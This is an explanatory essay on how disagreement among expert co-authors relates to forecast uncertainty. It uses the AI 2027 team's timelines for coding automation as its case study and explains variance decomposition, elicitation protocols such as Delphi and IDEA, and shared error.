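# What Disagreement Between Expert Co-authors Says About the Uncertainty of a Forecast

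## One report, several dates: the problem and the running case

Experts often make forecasts in groups. A central bank surveys dozens of economists about next year's inflation, or several researchers write a report together. Members of a group may read the same evidence, argue over it for months, and still disagree about when something will happen, with one saying 2028 and another 2033.

A reader of the report has two clues to how uncertain the date is. One is the range of dates each expert may give around a best guess, and the other is how far the experts' best guesses differ. The two can suggest very different amounts of uncertainty. Economists and meteorologists have long compared them, because they forecast constantly and soon learn how wrong they were. A forecast about a new technology has only one outcome, perhaps decades away, so its readers have to decide which clue to trust long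 before anyone can check.

### The basic terms

Suppose two engineers, Osei and Brandt, forecast when a road tunnel will open. Osei's *point forecast*, the single number or date given as the forecast, is 2030. Usually, as here, it is the *median date*, so Osei thinks the tunnel is as likely as not to have opened by then. Osei also gives an *80% interval* of 2028 to 2036, the range Osei thinks has an 80% chance of containing the opening date. By the usual convention, the other 20% splits evenly, 10% for an earlier opening and 10% for a later one. Brandt's median is 2032, with an 80% interval of 2029 to 2041.

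The *stated uncertainty* is the width of the range each engineer gives, which is eight years for Osei and twelve for Brandt. The *spread* is the distance between their central estimates, which is two years. These numbers need not match. Both engineers could give 2031 as their central estimate, for a spread of zero, while each still gave a range about ten years wide.

Osei and Brandt also have *shared information*, because both worked from the same geological survey and contractor's schedule. If the survey missed a band of wet clay that takes four years to dig through, the omission makes both forecasts four years earlier than they would otherwise have been, and the spread between them is still two years. Those four years are a *common error*, the part of the forecast error that every member of the group shares.

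A forecaster's most likely year can differ from their median year. A new technology can't arrive before today but may take decades, so the probabilities usually bunch up in the early years and trail off in a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over the following decades. The most likely single year, the *modal year*, is 2027, but the median falls late in 2029, when the running total passes 50%. So two people who name 2027 and 2029 may hold exactly the same view.

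### The April 2025 forecast

The running case comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. On 3 April 2025 the group published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that drew a great deal of attention. In it, AI systems come close to taking over all the coding at a leading AI company in early 2027, then speed up AI research itself, and by the end of that year far surpass people at every intellectual task.

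The year in the title is a mode. Co-author Eli Lifland recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as the most likely year for this takeoff, or close to it. Their medians were later. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it readable, reported at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

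The numbers came in supplements. In one of them, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) asked when the leading company would have a *superhuman coder*, the first big step in the story. This is an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Under the full definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many copies of the system as it has human research engineers, and each copy would on average finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer. The system doesn't have to decide which research to pursue.

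Three parties gave dates. Lifland had researched the robustness of AI systems and ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the Forecasting Initiative at RAND, a research institute. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, supplied a pooled estimate from three professional forecasters. Its *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) includes biographies of a mathematician with a strong record on the prediction site Metaculus and a former MIT researcher in brain and cognitive sciences.

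The forecasters shared a lot of information. They all relied on METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete, and on RE-Bench, a set of realistic engineering tasks from AI research. FutureSearch also adopted Lifland and Jurkovic's main method, which is to forecast when AI systems will reach the top of RE-Bench and then add the time needed to get from there to real work inside an AI company. Dan Schwarz, who took part for FutureSearch, described the RE-Bench date as a rough point of agreement among all the forecasters, and his team tried out its assumptions in the simulation code that Lifland and Jurkovic had made public.

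Lifland and Jurkovic reported results from two models. The time-horizon model extends METR's trend in task length until it reaches the level a superhuman coder would need, and the benchmarks-and-gaps model is the RE-Bench method. The last column gives each party's *all-things-considered forecast*, their final view after adjusting for what the models leave out. Each cell gives the median, with the 80% interval in brackets.

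| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | All-things-considered forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch (three forecasters) | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In the last column the medians run from 2028 to 2033, a spread of five years. The narrowest interval, Jurkovic's, is fourteen years wide. The other two are more than twenty-three years wide, but their exact widths are unknown because the published figures stop at 2050. All three intervals start in 2026 or 2027, so the forecasters roughly agreed on how soon the superhuman coder could arrive and differed mostly over how late. Each median also falls well inside the other two intervals, so FutureSearch,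 for example, considered 2028 plausible but too early as a central guess.

Every party's final date was later than the one it got from the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Lifland later explained in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that he moved his date because the model might rest on a confusion or be missing something, and because other ways of estimating the date gave later dates on the whole.

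The FutureSearch row pools three people, so the table does not show the disagreement among them, which FutureSearch acknowledges. The three rows span five years, but the five people's individual forecasts may span more.

### Three readings of the five-year gap

An outsider could most simply read the gap between 2028, 2030 and 2033 as a measure of the uncertainty, and there is a decent argument for doing so. People are not good at putting a number on their own ignorance, and the widths of their intervals depend a lot on feel. While estimating one of the inputs to the forecast, Lifland stretched his range and then decided to "widen my forecast a little more for good measure". That was candid and perhaps sensible, but it was not a measurement. Disagreement can be observed without asking forecasters to judge their own ignorance. If the evidence settled the date, competent people who had read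 all of it would give similar dates, so the distance between their dates shows how much uncertainty the evidence leaves. The gap does not have to equal the uncertainty in years. If wider gaps regularly go with larger errors, a reader could use a record of past gaps and errors to estimate the likely error from the gap.

The argument depends heavily on the forecasters' errors being roughly independent. It also fits poorly with the April 2025 table. If five years were the whole uncertainty, all three parties were far too unsure of their forecasts, whereas forecasters are better known for overconfidence.

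Another reading is that the gap is only a lower bound on the error. Part of this is arithmetic. Whenever the superhuman coder arrives, at least one of the 2028 and 2033 medians will be wrong by two and a half years or more. But the gap puts no upper limit on the error. If every date in the last column were six years later, the spread would still be five years.

Something like this happened within weeks. In the time-horizon model, Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians both fell in 2027, less than twelve months apart. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, prompted by suggestions from Peter Johnson, who was not one of the authors. Lifland's median moved by eighteen months, from August 2027 to February 2029, mostly because the revised model better accounted for diminishing returns in software research. Jurkovic published no revised figure, but he had been using the same model, and the closeness of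 the two original medians had not revealed the problem.

A second surprise was in the opposite direction, because the whole group had forecast too slow a pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that AI was already speeding up AI progress about 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 at under 4%.

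Co-authors also talk to each other, which makes it more likely that the gap between their dates is only a floor on the uncertainty. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2027 to 2028, mainly, he said, because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument had convinced him. He may well have been right to move, but from then on any flaw in that argument would have affected his forecast too, and a reader could no longer have found it by comparing his date with Lifland's. Treating the gap as a floor gives the reader little help, because it implies only that the uncertainty is more than five years, not how much more.

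The gap may instead mostly reflect temperament and *priors*, the beliefs people held before they looked at the evidence. If so, a five-year gap is evidence about Jurkovic, Lifland and the FutureSearch team more than about AI. Lifland has given some support for this view. When a reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked in 2026 why he and Kokotajlo still differed over coding automation, Lifland named two inputs to their model. He guessed that the biggest factor outside the model was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was heading.

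Their past forecasts also look like a matter of temperament. In the AI Futures Project's history of AGI medians, Kokotajlo's median was 2029 in 2021, 2027 in January 2024 and 2028 in April 2025. Lifland's was 2060, 2038 and 2031 on the same dates. Kokotajlo's was earlier each time. Lifland's 2060 partly reflected a rule of thumb that people drawn to AI safety lean towards short timelines, which is a belief about forecasters rather than computers.

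If this is right, the size of a gap depends on who is asked to forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic chose to ask FutureSearch. If they hadn't, the last column would show a gap of two years instead of five, even though the state of AI would be the same.

The same record is also the best evidence that temperament alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Two people whose forecasts were thirty-one years apart in 2021 were three years apart in 2025, and their temperaments can hardly have changed that much. Lifland attributes many of his changes to evidence, such as AI systems beating his expectations on mathematics tests. He also says that one change, in 2024, came at least in part from spending time around people with shorter timelines, so some of the convergence came from social influence.

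A gap between forecasters can partly reflect temperament and still be a lower bound on the uncertainty. But the readings lead people to measure that uncertainty differently. Someone who believes the first reading will measure it by the forecasters' differences and discount their wide intervals. Someone who believes the gap reflects temperament will look instead at the intervals or at how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out.

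### Eventual error as the test

We can choose between them by looking at *eventual error*, the distance between a forecast and what finally happens. Suppose the first superhuman coder arrives in 2031. The medians are then off by three years (Jurkovic), one year (Lifland) and two years (FutureSearch). The outcome lies between the medians, and the five-year gap looks like a fair guide. If it arrives in 2038, the errors are ten, eight and five years. The outcome is then far outside the range of the medians but inside all three intervals, so the stated uncertainty was the better guide. An arrival in 2027 would also fall outside the range of the medians and inside every interval. That is a real possibility, since in November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors all thought that a superhuman AI researcher, a milestone they place after coding automation, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody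 deliberately slowed development.

One arrival date cannot settle a general question, though. A single outcome inside a wide interval is weak evidence that the width was right, since a forecaster who says "some time this century" will usually be right too. The test needs many forecasts with known outcomes, which means going to fields that have them and then asking how far their lessons carry over to a one-off event. For someone holding several experts' dates for the same event, the work goes in this order:

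1. Make the estimates comparable, so that a difference in dates is not really a difference in the event, the conditions or the kind of number.
2. Measure the gap, and note the errors that it cannot reveal.
3. Find out why the experts disagree.
4. Judge whether the gap or the experts' stated confidence is the better guide to eventual error, using records from fields with many outcomes and from past technology forecasts.
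5. Combine the estimates and decide how wide the result should be.
6. Publish the disagreement alongside the combined forecast, and check both as the experts change their dates and the event comes closer or fails to arrive.

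## Making the estimates comparable before measuring the gap

The gap between two forecast dates measures disagreement only if both dates are for the same event. Osei and Brandt, who forecast 2030 and 2032 for the road tunnel, disagree by two years if both mean the day it opens to cars. If Brandt means the day it is open to heavy lorries as well, they may not disagree at all. Mismatches like this are common in forecasts of AI. Some are in the forecasts themselves, and others arise when readers mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another.

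### The same event

*AI 2027* forecasts a series of milestones, some of which have since changed. The definition of superhuman coder below dates from April 2025. The other definitions come from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the model that replaced the April models.

| Milestone | What the AI system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Run as thirty copies per human engineer, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer |
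| Automated Coder | Do the company's coding alone, as fast as its human coders would without any AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers |
| TED-AI (Top-Expert-Dominating AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional |

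The Automated Coder is a much weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, despite the similar names. It has to equal a human staff, whereas the superhuman coder supplies, on a naive count, 900 times as much labour (thirty copies at thirty times the speed). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a plainer test for the Automated Coder, under which a company would rather lose all its software engineers than its AI coding tools.

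With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gives late 2030 for the Automated Coder and December 2031 for the superhuman coder, so the change of definition shifts the date by about a year. Lifland's own median was 2030 for the superhuman coder in April 2025 and mid-2032 for the Automated Coder that December. Adjusted for the change of definition, his forecast moved back by closer to three years, compared with about two years between the unadjusted medians.

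TED-AI is a still later milestone. To make it testable, the team imagines placing the system in today's economy with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once. In April 2025 Lifland got his TED-AI date by adding a year to his superhuman coder date, which is why his median appears as 2030 in one place and 2031 in another.

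The size of a gap between two people also depends on the event. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was mid-2032, about two and a half years apart. Their medians for TED-AI were December 2030 and January 2035, four years apart. Comparing Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder with Lifland's date for TED-AI would give a gap of five years, about half of it from comparing different events. The direction of a disagreement can also change with the event. Lifland put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's estimate, but TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model's rate of progress after coding automation was too slow.

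Two estimates may not be comparable even if they use the same name for a milestone, because its definition can change. In April 2025, a superhuman AI researcher had to be thirty times as fast and thirty times as numerous as the company's researchers, as well as equal to the best of them. The December 2025 version only has to match the productivity of the best researchers.

Larger surveys have the same problem. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. A machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do their jobs, so one would expect the two dates to be close, but they are 69 years apart.

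The vocabulary is even looser outside the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people may be timing when they talk about "timelines", from the development of a system with a particular capability to the death of every human. Mowshowitz also uses "superintelligence" for systems at the level of the superhuman AI researcher and TED-AI, while the project reserves the word for its highest capability level.

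Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, summarized the authors' latest forecast as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, but they had given a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, a range centered on even odds. The choice of event matters because one of Tadepalli's objections is that the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI might have to wait for data from fields other than AI research. Someone could accept all the authors' dates for a superhuman AI researcher and still reject their dates for TED-AI on that ground.

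### The same statistic

Around the start of 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which also ran in the Guardian, reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that he had moved his estimate for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and pushed superintelligence out to 2034.

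In January the AI Futures Project clarified that the 2027 in these stories was the old modal year. The newspapers had compared it with the new model's output when every input was set to its median, and the Washington Post had also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. Several had also mistaken the default display on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, when it used Lifland's inputs. The apparent shift of several years in one man's forecast therefore came from comparing different kinds of estimate and, in part, different people's forecasts.

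The change is smaller when one forecaster's medians for the same or similar milestones are compared. Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 in April 2025, and his median for the Automated Coder at the end of the year was late 2029. His AGI median moved from 2028 to December 2030. Both are real delays, and the change of milestone makes the first look slightly smaller than it was, but neither is close to the seven years between 2027 and 2034.

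The website did label the default inputs as Lifland's, and the project has since switched them to Kokotajlo's. The project also acknowledged that it had not published its old medians or its new mode very prominently, which made the mistake easy.

An output "with median parameters" can be far from the median output. Suppose the tunnel needs two stages of digging, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, so a calculation that uses the medians gives two years in total. But both stages take one year only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the median for the whole job is eleven years. The AI Futures Model is much less lopsided, but it also has long tails, and the team warns that the two figures sometimes differ significantly.

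### The same condition

The April 2025 forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic contains estimates made under two sets of conditions. The chart at the top assumes no catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. The all-things-considered forecasts, which supplied the medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033, were meant to account for influences like geopolitics and the wider economy.

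Sixteen months later, the authors found that they had not agreed on this themselves. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their supporting documents implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but that they had not thought much about it and some of them had been assuming the opposite. They decided to make every later forecast conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

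Assuming that nobody interferes can move a median a long way. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 if nobody interferes, and a 30% chance that governments hold it back for decades. The overall chance of one by January 2030 is then 35% (0.7 × 0.5). The overall median is the later date by which the no-interference forecast reaches about 71%, because 0.7 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5.

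How much later that is depends on the tail. In August 2026 the authors gave these dates for the Automated Coder, all under the new condition:

| Author | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

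If all three put the chance of a long pause at 30%, Kokotajlo's median would move by less than two and a half years, since his 71% point has to come before April 2030. Lifland's could move by a decade or more. The gap between their medians would widen even though both had made the same allowance for politics. The gap between conditional forecasts is therefore not interchangeable with the gap between unconditional ones.

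### The same question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of more than 300 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. One of its early questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

The question asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, in December 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. A reader pointed out that this is a forecast of a vote share, not of the chance that each scenario happens. One panelist might be sure that progress will be moderate and expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that none do. Both would answer 23%, though the first puts the chance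 of rapid progress at about zero.

The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The old wording was a problem for anyone comparing LEAP with other forecasts, because it led them to compare a predicted vote share with probabilities. It would also have made any measure of disagreement on this question unreliable, since two panelists with opposite views of the future can give the same answer. On other questions the panel's disagreements are wide and easier to interpret.

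A forecast can depend on the form of the question, even when the subject is the same. The 2023 survey of AI academics found large differences between people who named the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, such as 50%, and people who gave the chance of the event by a fixed year. In principle, both kinds of answer describe the same probability curve. When two experts answer in different forms, some of the gap between them is probably due to the form alone.

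### Estimates made apart

The August 2026 table has none of these mismatches. Its three medians concern one event under one condition, and they run from November 2027 to January 2030, a spread of 26 months. How well this spread reflects the forecast's uncertainty still depends on whether the authors reached their dates separately. If one has partly adopted another's view, the gap has shrunk without anyone learning more about AI.

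Researchers who study expert judgement have developed procedures for this problem. The oldest, Delphi, came out of RAND in the 1950s. A coordinator sends every panelist the same questions, and each panelist answers alone. The coordinator then sends back a summary, typically the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, often with the reasons given by panelists whose answers were far from the rest. Panelists answer again in private, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Panelists don't learn who gave which number, so they can't give an answer extra weight because a famous expert gave it.

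Delphi has a respectable record in the experiments that Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups beat the plain average of separate individual estimates in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Many of these experiments used students and questions with known answers, so they were not close tests of forecasting a technology decades ahead.

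Feedback can help a panel, but it can also mislead it. In a 1971 study, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant told panelists that the group had rated one statement highly, although the actual rating was below average. In the next round the panel rated it above average. Convergence in a Delphi study is therefore weak evidence that the panelists have found the right answer, because some of them may only have moved towards the number they were shown.

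The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) allows more discussion. Each person researches the question and privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the percentage chance that the true value lies between the two limits. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names and leads a discussion of the evidence and of what the question means, but the members do not have to agree. Each person then makes a second private estimate. The facilitator widens or narrows the ranges to a common confidence level, so that one person's 60% range is not averaged with another's 90% range, and then averages the estimates.

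For *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), Victoria Hemming and colleagues asked 76 participants in eight groups to estimate fourteen future events on the Great Barrier Reef, then scored the answers against the outcomes. The pooled group estimates almost always scored better than individual ones, and the discussion round improved both. Part of the improvement came from clarifying ambiguous wording, so some of the gap between first-round estimates arose because participants had interpreted the questions differently.

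In Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley's Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts read a shared dossier of evidence, and each privately writes down plausible limits, a median and quartiles, the points that cut the distribution into four equally likely parts. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's numbers and shows the curves together. After discussing why they differ, the group agrees on one curve for what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole meeting. SHELF has been tested less than Delphi or IDEA, partly because people use it for one-off quantities whose true values may never become known. The final curve doesn't show how much the experts differed, so anyone who wants to measure disagreement needs the private curves from before the discussion.

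### How the authors' estimates ran together

The AI 2027 authors used some of these safeguards in August 2026. Each chose values for the model's inputs while trying not to look at the resulting dates. Lifland and colleagues are unusually open in their write-up about where this failed.

Kokotajlo's estimate of one input partly reflects deference to others. The co-authors' favourite method tracks *coding uplift*, how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. Its simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and the uplift at the Automated Coder at 20, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. Staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic pointed to a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt,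 a researcher at Redwood Research, who both had the sense that it was longer.

The simple model gives May 2028 with a doubling time of five months and about November 2027 with three and a half, so the choice moved the result by roughly half a year. Kokotajlo's deference may well have been wise, since an average of several informed guesses is usually more accurate than a single one. But it also moved his input towards Lifland's, and a reader who compared only their final dates would mistake some of the resulting closeness for independent agreement. Because Kokotajlo published the evidence as well as the adjustment, a reader can undo the adjustment.

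Lifland's lapse came at another point, when he saw the simple model's results before setting his own uplift inputs. Someone who knows which date each input will produce can unintentionally drift towards inputs that give a familiar date. The authors concede that they may all have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed. The two private rounds in Delphi and IDEA would not prevent this, because it can happen without any influence from other people. The remedy is to finalize the inputs before running the model.

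This problem predates the August update. In April 2025, Lifland and FutureSearch used the same distribution for when AI systems would reach the top of RE-Bench, with an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031. The four-year difference between their benchmarks-and-gaps medians therefore does not reflect any uncertainty about that date. In December 2025, the new joint model conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that the Automated Coder was less than five years away. He mostly went with the model, which moved his forecast later and closer to Lifland's.

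Agreement between methods raises the same question as agreement between people. By August 2026 the authors could date the Automated Coder in three ways, using METR's time horizons, coding uplift, or the revenue of the leading AI company. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three gave nearly the same date. He described the answers as independent and took their agreement as some reason to be slightly more confident.

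The three estimates were only partly independent. All three methods use the same model to turn forecasts of computing power and research labour into a path of AI progress, but they differ in how they locate the point on that path where an Automated Coder appears. If progress is faster or slower than the model assumes, all three dates move together. The August update corrected an error of this sort. The old code had treated today's rate of progress as if AI were not already contributing to it, which would have made the forecast date for the Automated Coder too early. Kokotajlo had also supplied the guesses for every method himself, so a general lean towards early dates could have affected all of them.

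The agreement between the three methods still justified a small gain in confidence. One method depends on the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, which nobody knows. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% interval for the time horizon a superhuman coder needs ran from one month to 1,200 years. The other two methods instead need a guess about the level of revenue or uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives, and the authors consider the uplift level much less uncertain than the time horizon. When all three methods give a similar date, a reader can worry less that the guess about time horizons is driving the result. The agreement doesn't protect against errors in what the methods share, such as the underestimated pace of progress that came to light in November 2026.

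## Measuring the gap and what it leaves out

In August 2026 the authors' medians for the Automated Coder were 26 months apart. A gap like this means little until a reader compares it with the uncertainty that each forecaster states. It would be a serious disagreement between people who each claimed to know the date to within a few months, but it is a small one between people who each allow for several decades.

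### Splitting the uncertainty of a pool

Osei and Brandt now plan a second tunnel with a colleague, Ferreira, and each forecasts how many years it will take to build. Their mean forecasts are 4, 6 and 11 years. Their standard deviations, which measure how widely each forecast spreads around its mean, are 3, 4 and 6 years. Their client combines the three forecasts by averaging the probabilities. For example, if Osei gives a 65% chance that the work takes less than five years, Brandt 40% and Ferreira 15%, the combined forecast gives 40%. Doing the same for every length of time produces the *linear pool*, the average of the three probability distributions.

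Drawing a number at random from the pool is the same as picking an engineer at random and then drawing from that engineer's distribution. The draws vary partly because each engineer is unsure and partly because the engineers differ. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is exactly the sum of a part from each source.

The variance of any distribution is the average of its squared values minus the square of its mean. So for an engineer with mean m and standard deviation s, the squared values average s² + m². Across the whole pool they average (average of s²) + (average of m²). Subtracting the square of the pool's mean, M, leaves:

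variance of the pool = average of s² + (average of m² − M²)

The part in brackets is the variance of the engineers' means, so it measures their disagreement. The rest is the average of their individual variances.

The individual variances are 9, 16 and 36, which average 20.3. The three means average 7 years and differ from that average by 3, 1 and 4 years, so their variance is (9 + 1 + 16) / 3, or 8.7. The pool's variance is the sum of these two figures, 29, and 30% of it comes from disagreement.

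That 30% widens the forecast less than one might expect, because variances add and standard deviations don't. The pool's standard deviation is 5.4 years, and it would be 4.5 if all three engineers had the same mean. A client who used only the differences between their means would get a standard deviation of 2.9 years, a little over half the pool's.

### Dates that may never come

Tunnels get built, so forecasts of their completion dates have well-behaved variances. A forecast of when a new technology will arrive usually has a long tail, and its variance depends mostly on where that tail ends.

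In December 2025 Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Suppose the arrival dates in the first 90% of that distribution average about 2040. Placing the last 10% at 2100 adds 324 to the variance, which alone gives a standard deviation of 18 years. Placing it at 2300 adds about 6,100, which alone gives a standard deviation of 78 years. Both cases fit Lifland's published numbers, including the median of mid-2032. If any of the last 10% is the probability that the Automated Coder never arrives, the mean and the variance are infinite.

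Surveys of economists have a milder form of the same problem. The European Central Bank asks forecasters to assign probabilities to ranges of euro-area inflation, and the highest range has no upper limit. To compute a variance, Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, closed that range at 10.62%, the highest inflation in the sample. The choice hardly mattered in most years, when forecasters put almost no probability in that range, but they put a lot there in 2022 and 2023. Vansteenberghe therefore treats the measured uncertainty for those surveys as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

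*Quantiles* avoid the problem. A quantile is the date by which a forecast reaches a given probability, so the median is the 50% quantile and an 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. Using them requires no assumption about what happens beyond the last one. A reader can also measure the gap separately at each level. In the August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder, the authors' 10% dates were five months apart, their medians 26 months apart and their 90% dates more than forty years apart. Most of their disagreement was about how late the milestone might come, and the gap between medians mostly doesn't reflect that.

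One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. It asked in which year at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would first report valuations of $10 billion. The median expert, the median member of the public and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) all gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027. They gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032, 2031 and 2033, respectively.

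Quantiles don't divide neatly into individual uncertainty and disagreement. Krüger (2026) proved in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* that some measures less sensitive to extreme values than the variance can still be split this way, as the variance can. The variance is half the average squared distance between two random draws from a distribution. One alternative uses the plain distance instead, and the pool's total still equals the average individual figure plus a disagreement term.

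Plain distance depends less on the tail than variance does. In Lifland's case, moving the last 10% of the probability from 2100 to 2300 multiplies that 10%'s contribution by about four, compared with nineteen for variance, although any chance of "never" still makes the total infinite. Plain distance also counts it as disagreement when two forecasters share a mean but differ in how unsure they are. The share of the total that comes from disagreement tends to be lower on this measure. If the three tunnel forecasts are bell curves, it is about 18%, against 30% for variance.

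### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement

The largest measurement for AI forecasts comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025). In it, 339 experts gave their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for quantities such as the share of American ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars. The researchers combined the answers to each question into one distribution and split its variance into two parts. Across all the questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%.

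When the pooled variance splits evenly between the experts' disagreement and their individual uncertainty, their central forecasts are spread about as widely as each expert's distribution. Two equally weighted forecasters with the same standard deviation would need means two standard deviations apart to produce an even split.

The share of the variance that came from disagreement differed somewhat by question. It was 47% for self-driving trips in both 2027 and 2030. For the percentage of new drug sales that would come from drugs discovered with AI, it was 59% in both of those years and 52% in 2040.

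Among other things, the panel forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's range from the 25% to the 75% quantile was 9% to 28%, and the pooled forecast's was 7% to 35%. A policymaker who consulted one typical expert would therefore have got a range about a third too narrow to represent the panel. One who looked only at the differences between the experts' central forecasts would have missed about half of the variance.

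Forecasts of the American economy can disagree much less. Krüger pooled two inflation forecasts, one from a survey of professional economists and one from a statistical model, for quarters between 1994 and 2024. On a version of the plain-distance measure, disagreement accounted for an average of 7% of the uncertainty about the current quarter. It reached 47% in the last quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis, and 52% in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic hit. In both quarters the economists expected lower inflation than the model did, and they were right. They had followed events during the quarter, while the model had data only from earlier quarters. The unusually large gap was a sign that one forecast contained information the other lacked.

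One year ahead, disagreement averaged 3% and never exceeded 16%. Both forecasts were less accurate at this range than at shorter ones, but they didn't differ more. In the two crisis quarters, their predictions for the following year were nearly the same.

The contrast with LEAP has several likely causes. LEAP's experts come from computer science, economics, industry and policy, and their questions have no settled forecasting method. Krüger pooled two forecasts that used much the same economic record, and the plain-distance measure tends to give lower percentages. Co-authors fall between the two cases because they work on an unsettled question but share evidence and often a model.

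Both splits describe stated beliefs. If all 339 experts have overlooked the same thing, their disagreement and individual uncertainty may not reflect it.

### The error that everyone shares

A simple model shows how much a group can miss in this way. Suppose each engineer's forecast is the sum of three parts:

forecast = truth + shared error + own error

The shared error might come from the geological survey that all three engineers read. Each engineer also makes an individual error of judgement, independent of the others'. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 4 years and each individual error has a standard deviation of 2 years.

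Subtracting Brandt's forecast from Osei's cancels both the truth and the shared error, leaving only the difference between their individual errors. The same is true of the other pairs, so the standard deviation of the three forecasts will be about 2 years however large the shared error is.

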